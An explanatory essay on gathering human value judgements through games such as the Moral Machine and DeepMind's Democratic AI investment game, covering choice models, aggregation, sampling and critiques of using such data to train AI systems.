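# Using Public Games to Gather Human Values for Training AI

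## What a values game is, and what AI training needs from it

A values game is a game built to find out what its players think should be done, so that developers can train AI systems on the answers. In one small example, the player controls a rescue drone above a city. Two buildings are on fire, one holding many people and the other a few, and the player decides where to send the drone. The software stores the results in a database. Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025) built the game as a demonstration at the University of Southampton and describe it in *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*. They left testing it with real users and training drones on players' choices for later.

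The wider proposal has four steps:

1. Somebody makes a societal choice playable: whom to rescue, how to share wealth, which technologies to allow.
2. People play.
3. Researchers estimate the players' values from what they chose.
4. A developer trains an AI system on the estimate.

A team could do the first three of these steps well and still have nothing a developer can use. The list also leaves out aggregation, which comes between estimating and training. Players disagree, so someone needs a rule for turning their differing judgements into one target or several. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) treats aggregation as a separate stage between elicitation (getting people to reveal their values, by asking them or by watching them choose) and training. So does the Southampton team's research roadmap, *Ethical Alignment of AI Systems*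 (CCAIS, 2025).

Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, discussed attempts to learn values from the choices that crowds of people make in story scenarios, and pointed out that this requires a great many recorded choices. They also doubted that one scenario, such as the trolley problem (a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one), could suit every application, and instead tried out an unfinished story about ordering a robot nanny. The developers of a commercial dilemma game, *Elementary Trolleyology*, have since promised players in its VGDB listing that their choices and arguments feed research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, but the listing's blurb gives no results.

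### Serious games and their neighbours

The term "serious game" goes back to Clark C. Abt's book of that name from the 1970s. Breuer and Bente (2010) quote his definition in *Why so serious?*: games with "an explicit and carefully thought-out educational purpose" that people do not play mainly for amusement. Later writers extended the term to therapy, advertising and art, until most definitions agreed only that the purpose goes beyond entertainment. A values game is a serious game in this broader sense, though unusually it is the researcher who learns from it.

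A values game is probably most like the games that put players to work for science. *Serious Games and AI* (Pérez, Castro and López, 2023) lists several, including the ESP Game, in which two players label images for computers by guessing each other's labels for a photograph, and Foldit, in which players predict the structure of proteins. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure, but there is no answer key for whether wealth ought to go to the poorest.

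Gamified surveys are harder to distinguish from values games. *From game design elements to gamefulness* defines gamification as the use of game design elements in non-game contexts, and *A Review of Issues in Gamified Surveys* (2017) covers examples ranging from playfully reworded questions to whole questionnaires that respondents answer while their avatars cross a fantasy land. In all of these the respondent is still answering a question, whereas in the full form of a values game the player's action changes the game's world and the player has to deal with the change for a turn or two. Some of the best-known cases are borderline. Deshmukh and colleagues count the Moral Machine, a website of pictured driving dilemmas, as a serious game, while Pérez and colleagues describe it as a gamified environment.

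Other games look like values games but have a different aim. *Agents of ViTAL* (2026) teaches middle-school pupils ethics by having them take part in a school's decision about adopting AI. The Prime Minister Game, which Franklin (2026) presents in *Using Serious Games to Improve Public Comprehension of Utility Frameworks*, is closer to a values game. The player sets policy for a whole population's wellbeing while trying to win re-election. Franklin plans to compare players with people who only read about the same trade-off between average wellbeing and equality, and to analyse the game's logs for what drives learning. Those logs would contain choices about who gets what, so another researcher could in principle use them to study players' values, but would have to separate the choices that expressed a view of justice from those made to win votes.

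In some games, the player is an AI model. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models through scenes from the commercial game *Detroit: Become Human*, whose android heroes must weigh human orders, human safety and their own survival. Nine of the 12 behaved significantly differently in the full scene than in a bare text version of the same dilemma. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses an older benchmark of this kind, MACHIAVELLI, which has 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenarios. Human judgement enters such benchmarks through the scoring. In ABHBench, three of the researchers rated every option for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation and settled their differences by discussion, without drawing on the values of a wider public.

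### How developers train models on human judgements

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large and unsorted body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data so that it behaves in a particular way. The simplest version, as Klingefjord and colleagues explain, uses demonstrations, which are good replies that people write and the model learns to imitate.

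Comparisons are the more common kind of data. A person, usually a paid labeller, looks at two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply in line with what labellers would choose. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that leaves out the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. In another variant, constitutional AI, people supply only a short list of written principles, and a language model applies them to produce the comparisons.

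Game data could plausibly enter at any of these points. Players' moves might serve as demonstrations, their choices as comparisons, and a summary of what they decided as a list of principles. But a choice in the drone game is an awkward substitute for a labeller's comparison, because the player compares two burning buildings rather than two pieces of text.

### From choices to numbers

Getting from a pile of choices to a score takes a choice model, a formula for the probability that a person picks one option over another given what each is worth. Write u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> for the worth of options A and B. The basic version is

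P(A over B) = e^(u<sub>A</sub>) / (e^(u<sub>A</sub>) + e^(u<sub>B</sub>))

where e is the constant 2.718... If the two options are worth the same, each gets half the choices. As the gap widens, the better one approaches certainty. Only the gap matters, since adding ten to both worths changes nothing.

Researchers use the formula in reverse to estimate worth from choices. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded choices send the drone to the crowded building (A) and 30 to the other (B). Dividing the first probability by the second gives e^(u<sub>A</sub> − u<sub>B</sub>) = 0.70 / 0.30, so the gap in worth is the natural logarithm of 2.33, or about 0.85. A split of 90 to 10 would give a gap of about 2.20. Training a reward model is the same operation on a large scale. The developer adjusts the model's scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

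The 0.85 depends on an assumption about how reliably people choose, so it isn't a direct measure of moral importance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of the model, known as Boltzmann rationality, in which a factor β multiplies every worth. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they choose the better option more reliably. The formula above sets β to 1. If β is 2, the same 70 to 30 split implies a gap of only 0.42, so careful players with a mild view and careless players with a strong one can leave identical records. The number is also the same whether 70 people would always pick the fuller building and 30 never would, or everyone wavers and picks it seven times in ten. A fair aggregation rule might well treat the disagreement in the first crowd differently from the shared doubt in the second.

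The model also assumes that the odds between two options stay fixed whatever other options are available. If a game adds a third burning building exactly like the crowded one, the model predicts shares of 7/17, 7/17 and 3/17. The small building's share drops from 30% to about 18%, even though nobody who chose it on principle has a reason to change. People's mistakes are also often systematic, while the formula allows only for random ones. For example, people react to how a choice is framed and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

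### Behaviour, preference and value judgement

A game records behaviour, such as where a player sent a drone. Calling that behaviour a preference adds the interpretation that the player ranked one option above the other. A value judgement differs from a preference because it is a view of what ought to be done or what matters more, not of what the person would enjoy or profit from. A player who thinks rescuers ought to save the greater number will send the drone to the crowded building, but so may a player who found that building nearer or expected more points for it.

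Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that a preference is only an ordering, which people construct from their reasons and values. Anyone who knows the ordering without the reasons will struggle to predict what the same person would endorse in a new situation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that preferences bundle values with other signals and carry no record of why anyone holds them. Klingefjord and colleagues take a working criterion from the philosopher Charles Taylor, that values are the considerations people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, and only the second consideration counts as a value.

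*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) raises a more basic objection to training AI on the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People choose things that harm them, some want to see others fail, and those deprived all their lives may have learned to ask for little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Gabriel adds that no amount of data on what people do, or even on what they believe, settles what ought to be done, because people can be mistaken. That seems right, and it means a values game could not settle the question either. This limit is less damaging than it sounds, since Gabriel also accepts that in practice an AI system can only follow some set of beliefs about value. It remains unclear whose beliefs the system should follow and how to combine them.

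"Shared values" can mean that a specified population agrees on the values themselves. Gabriel discusses what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principle for different reasons, and takes human rights as the leading candidate. The term can also mean that people still disagree about values but accept the procedure that settled the matter. When Klingefjord and colleagues had 500 Americans judge which values were wiser in particular situations, 89% thought the resulting map of values was fair, even if their own values had not come out on top.

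People can easily agree on content when it is vague. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that one of the statements that won broad support in an earlier public exercise was that the AI should always do the right thing. A game has an advantage here because a player must make a specific choice, such as where to send the drone. But a 70 to 30 result is not agreement on content, and it counts as agreement on procedure only if the minority accepts how the result was reached. Even then, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), agreement on procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place.

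### The case for games

Advocates of games start from the premise that people find it hard to state their values in the abstract. Deshmukh and colleagues describe ethical preferences as latent, dependent on context and liable to change, and cite studies in which questionnaires captured them poorly because people did not fully know their own preferences. But if people cannot report their values accurately, it is hard to tell whether a game does better, because researchers have no reliable report to check it against. And if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that people construct preferences as they go, a game may partly create the judgement it records. Deshmukh and colleagues had not yet compared their game with a questionnaire.

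A related argument is that play makes trade-offs and consequences visible. Pérez and colleagues say interactive games produce more engagement and empathy than other media and loosen people's inhibitions. Gabriel notes that observed behaviour is a poor guide to emergencies, since few people are ever seen in one, but a game can simulate emergencies such as fires repeatedly. However, the consequences a player sees are the ones the designer programmed. If a tax ruins the economy in the game, players who vote against it may be expressing a value or may just have learned the game's rules.

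The last argument for games is that they can reach many people. Griffiths, Ower and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming as a Medium for the Expression of Citizens' Views*, explored games as a link between citizens and policymakers who find it increasingly hard to read public sentiment. Pérez and colleagues are enthusiastic about how much data games can gather, but they concede that academic experiments with serious games, with a few exceptions such as the Moral Machine, suffer from small and biased samples. They add that most games need to be validated separately, so one game's success is little evidence that the next will work.

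### Five tests of usable data

Evidence could support or undermine all of these arguments. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a training target built from human values should be fine-grained, generalisable, scalable, robust to manipulation, legitimate and auditable. For game data, five tests cover most of what matters in that list.

1. The data measure values. Players' choices have to reflect their view of what ought to be done, more than their taste, their wish to win or their confusion about the controls. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who receives a kidney, points out that every system trained to reproduce people's moral judgements presupposes accurate elicitation.
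2. The data cover the right people. These are the people whom the AI system will affect, and they may have little in common with those who enjoy the game. Somebody also has to decide whether the judgements of the cruel or the fanatical count, a question Gabriel raises about any attempt to learn values from large bodies of data.
3. The judgements carry over to new situations. If the crowded building always stands on the left, a model could learn to favour the left. The designers of the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) built a test for this kind of error, which checks whether a model has picked up a deep value, such as justice, or a shallow preference that happened to accompany it.
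4. The data fit a training method. A developer needs demonstrations, comparisons or principles in a form that bears on what the system will actually do, which for a language model means writing text.
5. Those affected can accept the procedure. They need to be able to see who took part, how the choices were combined and what the result changed in the system's behaviour, and to find all this fair even where their own view lost. It also has to be hard for an organised group to swing the outcome by flooding the game with players.

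## Dilemma games: choosing who is saved

The Moral Machine, a website of driving dilemmas, is probably the largest attempt so far to collect value judgements through play. Its makers launched it in June 2016 to learn how people think a self-driving car should behave when a crash is unavoidable and somebody will die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) calls it a "serious game" and reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A second team, with some of the same members, used the data to build a program that decides new dilemmas.

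### What the player sees

The player sees two pictures of the same road and decides what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one picture the car stays on course and in the other it swerves, and skulls mark the characters who die. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer. A button opens a written description for anyone who can't make out the figures.

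After 13 dilemmas, the site shows players which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how their priorities compare with those of other players. They can share this summary with friends, fill in a survey about themselves, or start another round.

Nothing a player does affects the next dilemma, so the game closely resembles a survey. One advantage for measuring values is that players can't earn points or win, so they aren't choosing to raise a score. Awad and colleagues admit that the dilemmas are unrealistically simple. Each one assumes that the car can identify everyone exactly and that anyone it hits will die.

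### How the software builds a dilemma

The game has a cast of 20 characters, among them a girl, an elderly man, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an athlete, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a round test six attributes, two dilemmas for each, and the thirteenth is completely random. To build an age dilemma, the software draws between one and five matched pairs, such as a boy and a man, and puts the younger of each pair on one side and the older on the other. The groups are then equal in size and sex. For a dilemma about numbers, it puts identical characters on both sides and adds extra ones to one of them. The supplement by Awad and colleagues counts the possible line-ups:

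| Attribute | The two sides | Possible line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans or pets | 193,038 |
| Social value | higher or lower standing | 58,547 |
| Gender | female or male | 791 |
| Age | younger or older | 461 |
| Fitness | fitter or less fit | 461 |
| Number | more or fewer characters | 1,168,629 |

Three more attributes vary in every dilemma. Swerving spares either the first group or the second, which gives two options. The game never puts both groups in the car, so either the first group is in the car, the second is, or both are on the road, which gives three. The pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal, which also gives three. Each line-up therefore has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions, for a total of about 26 million dilemmas.

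The software picks these features at random so that no two always appear together. If the young always crossed legally, for example, nobody could tell whether players preferred to save the young or to save people who obey signals. The software also swaps the left and right pictures at random.

Randomness can't remove the designers' judgements, though. They still had to decide that an executive has higher standing than a homeless person. Awad and colleagues say that these categories reflect common perceptions, which they don't endorse.

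### The average marginal component effect

A dilemma mixes several attributes, so a single choice doesn't show which one the player acted on. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which uses people's choices between whole packages to estimate how much each feature matters. For each attribute, it gives an average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that players spare a group when that attribute of the group changes, averaged over all the other attributes.

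This invented example has 200 choices between a young group and an elderly group of the same size, with one group crossing legally and the other illegally.

| Who is crossing legally | Choices | Spare the young | Spare the elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young group | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The elderly group | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The effect of age is the difference between the column averages. Players spare the young 90% of the time in the first row and 60% in the second, or 75% on average. They spare the elderly 10% and 40% of the time, or 25% on average. The effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

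The same choices also give the effect of crossing legally. Players spare the legal group 90% of the time in the first row and 40% in the second, an average of 65%. They spare the illegal group an average of 35% of the time, so the effect is the difference, 0.30.

The result depends on the mix of dilemmas being averaged. If the game showed the first row three times as often as the second and an analyst pooled everything, the effect of age would rise to 0.65 without any player changing their mind. The Moral Machine did show dilemmas without crossing signals more often than the others. Awad and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this, which they could do because they knew how often the software produced each kind. But reweighting can't reveal how often such situations arise on real roads, so the average describes only the game's mix of dilemmas.

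### What players chose

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect for age was 0.49, meaning that players choosing between a younger and an older group spared the younger one about three times in four. Players also favoured people crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people, and women, though less strongly. The weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, or roughly a 53 to 47 split.

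The random dilemmas made it possible to compare single characters. Players were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat. They were also less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

The results were similar for the first dilemma in a round and the thirteenth, for the left picture and the right one, and for phones and computers. The effects were larger when players had opened the written description, so confusion about the drawings probably weakened the measured preferences a little. Among the 492,921 players who completed the survey, no preference reversed when players were split by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, although women did so more.

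Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 players, described each by its nine effects and had a clustering algorithm group the most similar ones. Three clusters came out:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan as well as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, together with France and some territories with French ties.

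The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. The preference for sparing pedestrians varied little across the three clusters, as did the preference for sparing people who crossed legally.

Some of the differences correlate with known features of the countries. Players from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more (a correlation of 0.41), and players from countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues take such patterns as evidence that the game measures something real, which seems fair, since random clicking wouldn't correlate with income inequality. But the patterns don't show whether players were expressing a considered view of what ought to happen or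 the prejudices they live with, and the inequality result fits prejudice at least as well.

### Who played

Nobody selected the players, who found the site and decided to take part. Of those who answered the survey, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. That makes them a reasonable group to ask about buying such a car, but they don't necessarily represent the pedestrians it might hit.

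Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers by group so that the sample matched the US population, a method called post-stratification. They divided players by age, gender, income and education into 300 cells and compared them with census survey data. Twenty cells, covering less than 4% of the American population, had no players. After reweighting, only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. The method assumes that players resemble people in the same group who never visited the site, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They didn't repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries.

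Calculating a worldwide average also requires deciding how much weight to give each country. The number of players per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues considered weighting every player equally, weighting every country equally, and weighting countries by population, and they found each option both justifiable and open to criticism. They weighted every player equally in the published worldwide effects, so the countries with the most players influenced the results most.

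### From choices to a decision rule

The effects describe players as a group, but a car would need a rule for dilemmas that nobody has played. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a rule from 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons by 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. Their system was early and simple by the standards of today's AI, but it included every step from the game to a decision.

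First, the program learns a set of weights for each voter. It describes each outcome with 23 numbers: how many characters of each of the 20 types are involved, how many characters there are in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has one weight per number, and an outcome's worth to that voter is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight.

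Take an invented voter who gives 0.5 to each adult spared, 0.8 to each child and 0.4 to a legal crossing. Sparing two adults who crossed illegally is worth 1.0 to this voter, and sparing one child who crossed legally is worth 1.2. The choice model then turns the gap into a probability:

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here x and z are the two outcomes, β is the voter's list of weights, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert the gap into a probability, as the exponential formula did in the previous section. With a gap of 0.2, the model gives this voter about a 58% chance of sparing the child. In practice the program works backward, estimating the weights from the voter's recorded choices.

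Next, the program averages all 1.3 million voters' lists of weights into a single list. Noothigattu and colleagues did this because a car can't run a million models in the split second an emergency allows.

For a new dilemma, the program multiplies each outcome's numbers by the averaged weights and picks the outcome with the highest total. The researchers proved that if the averaged model represents the crowd, this choice would be a winner under a wide range of common voting rules, so the designer doesn't have to choose among them. The proof doesn't establish whether one averaged model fairly represents 1.3 million people.

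To test that, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the program's choices with a simulated vote among the voters' individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures measure only the error introduced by averaging the models. The individual models may themselves have been inaccurate, since each voter had made about 14 choices, too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with only ten features, the method found the correct group winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

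The researchers expected much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. They also pointed to later work that estimates all the voters' weights together, so that each voter's estimate is partly based on everyone else's choices. This improves predictions, although it must also move the estimates for unusual voters closer to the average.

Some of the team applied the same approach outside a game, for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide who receives donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared possible recipients, many of them answering up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This suggests that a small group of informed people who answer at length may be more useful for this purpose than a million visitors who answer 14 questions each, at least when it is clear who is affected.

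### What averaging does to minorities

Suppose 70% of voters care only about saving more lives and 30% care only about saving the young, and everyone gives their one concern a weight of 1. Averaging the weights gives 0.7 for numbers and 0.3 for youth. The two camps disagree whenever one group is larger and the other is younger. If the gaps in numbers and youth are each measured from 0 to 1, the minority wins only when the youth gap is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times the numbers gap. If all gap sizes are equally likely, that happens in 3 out of 14 disputes, or about 21%.

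So a 30% minority gets its way 21% of the time. That is less than its share, but it would always lose if each dilemma were decided by a separate majority vote.

A minority does worse when it wants the opposite of what the majority wants. If 70% of players give youth a weight of 1 and 30% give it −1 because they put elders first, the average is 0.4 and the minority loses every dispute about age. The real data seem closer to this case. If the program agreed with a vote among individual models in 98.2% of two-option dilemmas, then the outvoted side nearly always lost under averaging too. Countries can lose out in the same way, since a single worldwide list of weights would favour the young more than players in the Eastern cluster did.

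Averaging also gives some voters more influence than others. The model doesn't distinguish consistent answers from strong feelings, so it assigns larger weights to consistent voters. A player who understood this could decide every dilemma on age alone and shift the average more than someone who weighed every factor honestly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this problem, drawing on a long literature about strategic voting.

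Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the crowd as several typical voters instead of one, which they hope would be more accurate. This might also keep a minority view visible, though they don't discuss minorities. They leave open how to combine the typical voters into a decision, and the fairness question would arise again at that step.

### The missing option of equal treatment

Players of the Moral Machine cannot say that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about car policy, using samples roughly matched to each population. Half had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

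When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when equal treatment was added as a third option, 97.9% chose that instead. Equal treatment was also the most common answer on age, status, fitness and every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Two further studies had similar results. One reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6% still wanted it to ignore gender. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In the other study, participants chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that ignored personal features and considered only things like the number of people at risk. Bigman and Gray also argue that if a game forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, it might well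 reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

In their published reply, Awad and colleagues argue that players who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, for instance by always letting the car go straight on. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They also object to the wording of the first study, in which the two unequal options mention killing and the equal one doesn't. They say "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would also describe the equal option but attract fewer people. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording, support for equality dropped by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

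Their third point rests on unpublished data. After a round, players could set nine sliders to show how much each attribute ought to matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding still appeared. For gender, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians, the most common setting was equal treatment. The sliders clearly conflicted with the dilemmas only on status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have picked up a bias that players would not want a car to act on.

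The slider results are good evidence, but the sliders weren't neutral. Each one started at a position that the site had estimated from the player's earlier choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. The midpoint also wasn't labeled as representing equality. Bigman and Gray's two-option group closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results with a much better sample. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the answers people could choose, and a more representative set of players wouldn't remove it.

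It remains unclear how many people really want cars to favour children. The case against the forced choices is much stronger on gender and status, because the slider results match those of the experiment. A system trained on those choices would learn to discriminate in ways that most people reject when asked directly. A game can easily fix part of this by adding a button for "these differences should not matter", but given the dispute over wording, the button's label would need testing too.

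### Should public opinion decide?

Gabriel's point that people can be mistaken about what ought to be done would apply even if the measurements were perfect. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can make "credible" decisions, which are not necessarily ethical. It also argues that the designers made their own ethical choice by leaving race and ethnicity out of the game. After that choice, the results neither accurately reflected a culture's values nor followed from an ethical principle.

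Awad and colleagues have a partial answer. They say they aimed to inform policymakers, and that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. Their example is Germany, where an ethics commission drew up rules for automated driving in 2017. Players agreed with the rule that puts human life before animal life, but clearly disagreed with the rule that forbids any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that officials who keep the second rule should be ready to explain it, because there will be a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Their use of the data is modest and sensible, since they don't ask Germany to change the rule.

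The same paper is more ambitious near its end, where it expresses the hope that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences". The voting system also goes well beyond informing people, since it was proposed as a way to automate decisions with the Moral Machine's data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that one of the Moral Machine's makers called its purpose purely descriptive, while three of them also co-wrote that proposal. It dates the proposal to a month after the main results, but an early version appeared in 2017, a year before them, so the project had both aims for most of its duration.

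Noothigattu and colleagues instead defend automation by arguing that philosophers have failed for centuries to agree on ethical principles, that a machine still has to act, and that society's view is the best available approximation of the right principles. They would use the vote only when neither technical ways of avoiding the crash nor legal constraints settled the matter. They also want later versions to apply agreed ethical principles first and use the vote as a fallback.

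That would answer much of the objection, but it would leave the players with little to decide. The German rule would require a designer to delete the weights for age, gender, fitness and status. The remaining weights would mostly favor humans over animals and more lives over fewer, preferences that could have been discovered without collecting 40 million decisions.

### Newer dilemma games

The Moral Machine's data are public, and researchers still use them. Much of the recent work gives language models the same kind of dilemma, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026). Newer games have also moved from dilemmas about cars to comparing people with language models.

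Culture Machines (CUMA) comes from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. In its game, Cosmic Conversations, the player is a cosmic being who tells stories to a space traveller and chooses one of two endings for each. The characters belong to an invented people, the "Domonites", but are familiar types: old, young, large, athletic, pregnant and homeless people, along with doctors, executives and pets. The alien setting might make players less attached to their own society's rules, or it might just make the choices feel less serious. In its *Consent Form*, RIKEN promises a scientific article and public release of the anonymous choices. Neither appears to have come out yet.

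DilemmaDash uses short scenarios in which the player is, for example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, or a police officer writing a report on the use of force. People and AI systems answer the same questions. The site places them all on one map using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates hidden traits from patterns of answers. Its makers want an independent benchmark to show whether the values of AI systems drift over time. They describe the project as early but active and have committed to publishing the full dataset, their methods and a paper, though there is no sign yet of a public dataset. DilemmaDash's front page, *What do you really believe?*, tells players that their choices help ensure AI systems reflect what people like them believe, but nothing on the site explains how the choices would reach a developer.

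*Elementary Trolleyology* would collect the richest material of the three. According to VGDB, the game has players give reasons, shows them where they contradict themselves, and includes an editor for building and sharing new dilemmas. Reasons, which the Moral Machine does not collect, could help to separate value judgements from whims. But challenging players may change the views being recorded. In February 2026, Steam, the online shop, still listed the game as not yet available. There is no public evidence that data from any of these three games have been used to train a model.

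## Investment games: voting on rules after playing under them

In an investment game, people play for money under one rule for sharing wealth, then under a second, and vote for the one they would rather keep. Unlike players of the Moral Machine, they have to live with the outcome. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, working mostly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained an AI system to find a sharing rule that would win such votes. The system was tiny by current standards and could only divide coins, but it is still the clearest case of researchers training an AI policy on how people played a game about a societal choice, then letting new players judge the result.

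### The game

Four strangers play together online. At the start of each round, one of them receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. These endowments are assigned at random and stay the same for the whole session. Each player privately puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" divides it among the four.

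If the referee always divides the fund equally, each coin put in becomes 1.6 coins, but the player who gave it gets back only 0.4. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by giving nothing. In the experiments, contributions under equal division fell from round to round.

Each session began with ten rounds of equal division. Players then played ten rounds under referee A and ten under referee B. One referee used the AI's rule and the other used a rival rule. Players saw what everyone gave and received, but they had to work out each referee's rule from experience and didn't know who or what the referees were. They then voted for A or B, answered seven questions and played four final rounds. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. The researchers recruited players in Britain and the United States through crowdsourcing websites.

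### One round under three rules

Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three others, which they named after positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, on the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting position.

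Suppose a group has endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The rich player contributes 5 coins and the others contribute all 4 of theirs, so the fund is 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player contributed. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so the rich player receives 0.5/3.5 of the fund and each of the others receives 1/3.5.

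| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each other player | Rich player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The liberal egalitarian rule looks best for the three poorer players, but it gives the rich player little reason to contribute. If the rich player had contributed nothing, they would have finished the round with 10 coins instead of 8.9, and each of the others would have received 6.4 instead of 7.8. In the experiments, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others had less. A popular rule therefore has to share generously while still giving the rich player a reason to contribute.

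The three rules belong to a larger family, which Koster and colleagues defined with two dials, v and w:

payout = v × relative part + (1 − v) × absolute part

absolute part = 1.6 × [w × c + (1 − w) × c′]

relative part = 1.6 × (C/P) × [w × ρ + (1 − w) × ρ′]

Here c is the player's contribution in coins, ρ is that contribution as a fraction of the endowment, and c′ and ρ′ are the averages of c and ρ for the other three players. C and P are the group's totals of coins and fractions. The parameter w sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution, and v sets whether coins or fractions count. The libertarian rule has w = 1 and v = 0, the liberal egalitarian rule has both at 1, and w = 1/4 gives everyone the same payout. The liberal egalitarian rule won when the researchers ran a tournament between rules from across this family, with simulated players as voters. They expected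 it to be the hardest rule for the AI to beat.

### How the AI learned its rule

The researchers first recorded about 4,000 people playing pilot games. They then trained neural networks to imitate these players by predicting how much each would contribute in the next round, given what everyone had contributed and received so far. The AI could train on any number of games with these imitation players, whereas training with live players would have been too slow and expensive.

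The imitation players also needed a way to vote. Pilot players' votes depended most on their payouts relative to their endowments, so the researchers used a choice model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (a − b)))

where a and b are the player's total payouts under A and B, each divided by the player's endowment. This is the formula from the first section with β set to 1.4. A player with 4 coins per round who receives 2 coins more under A has about a 67% chance of voting for A. For a player with 10 coins per round, the same 2 coins give a chance of only 57%.

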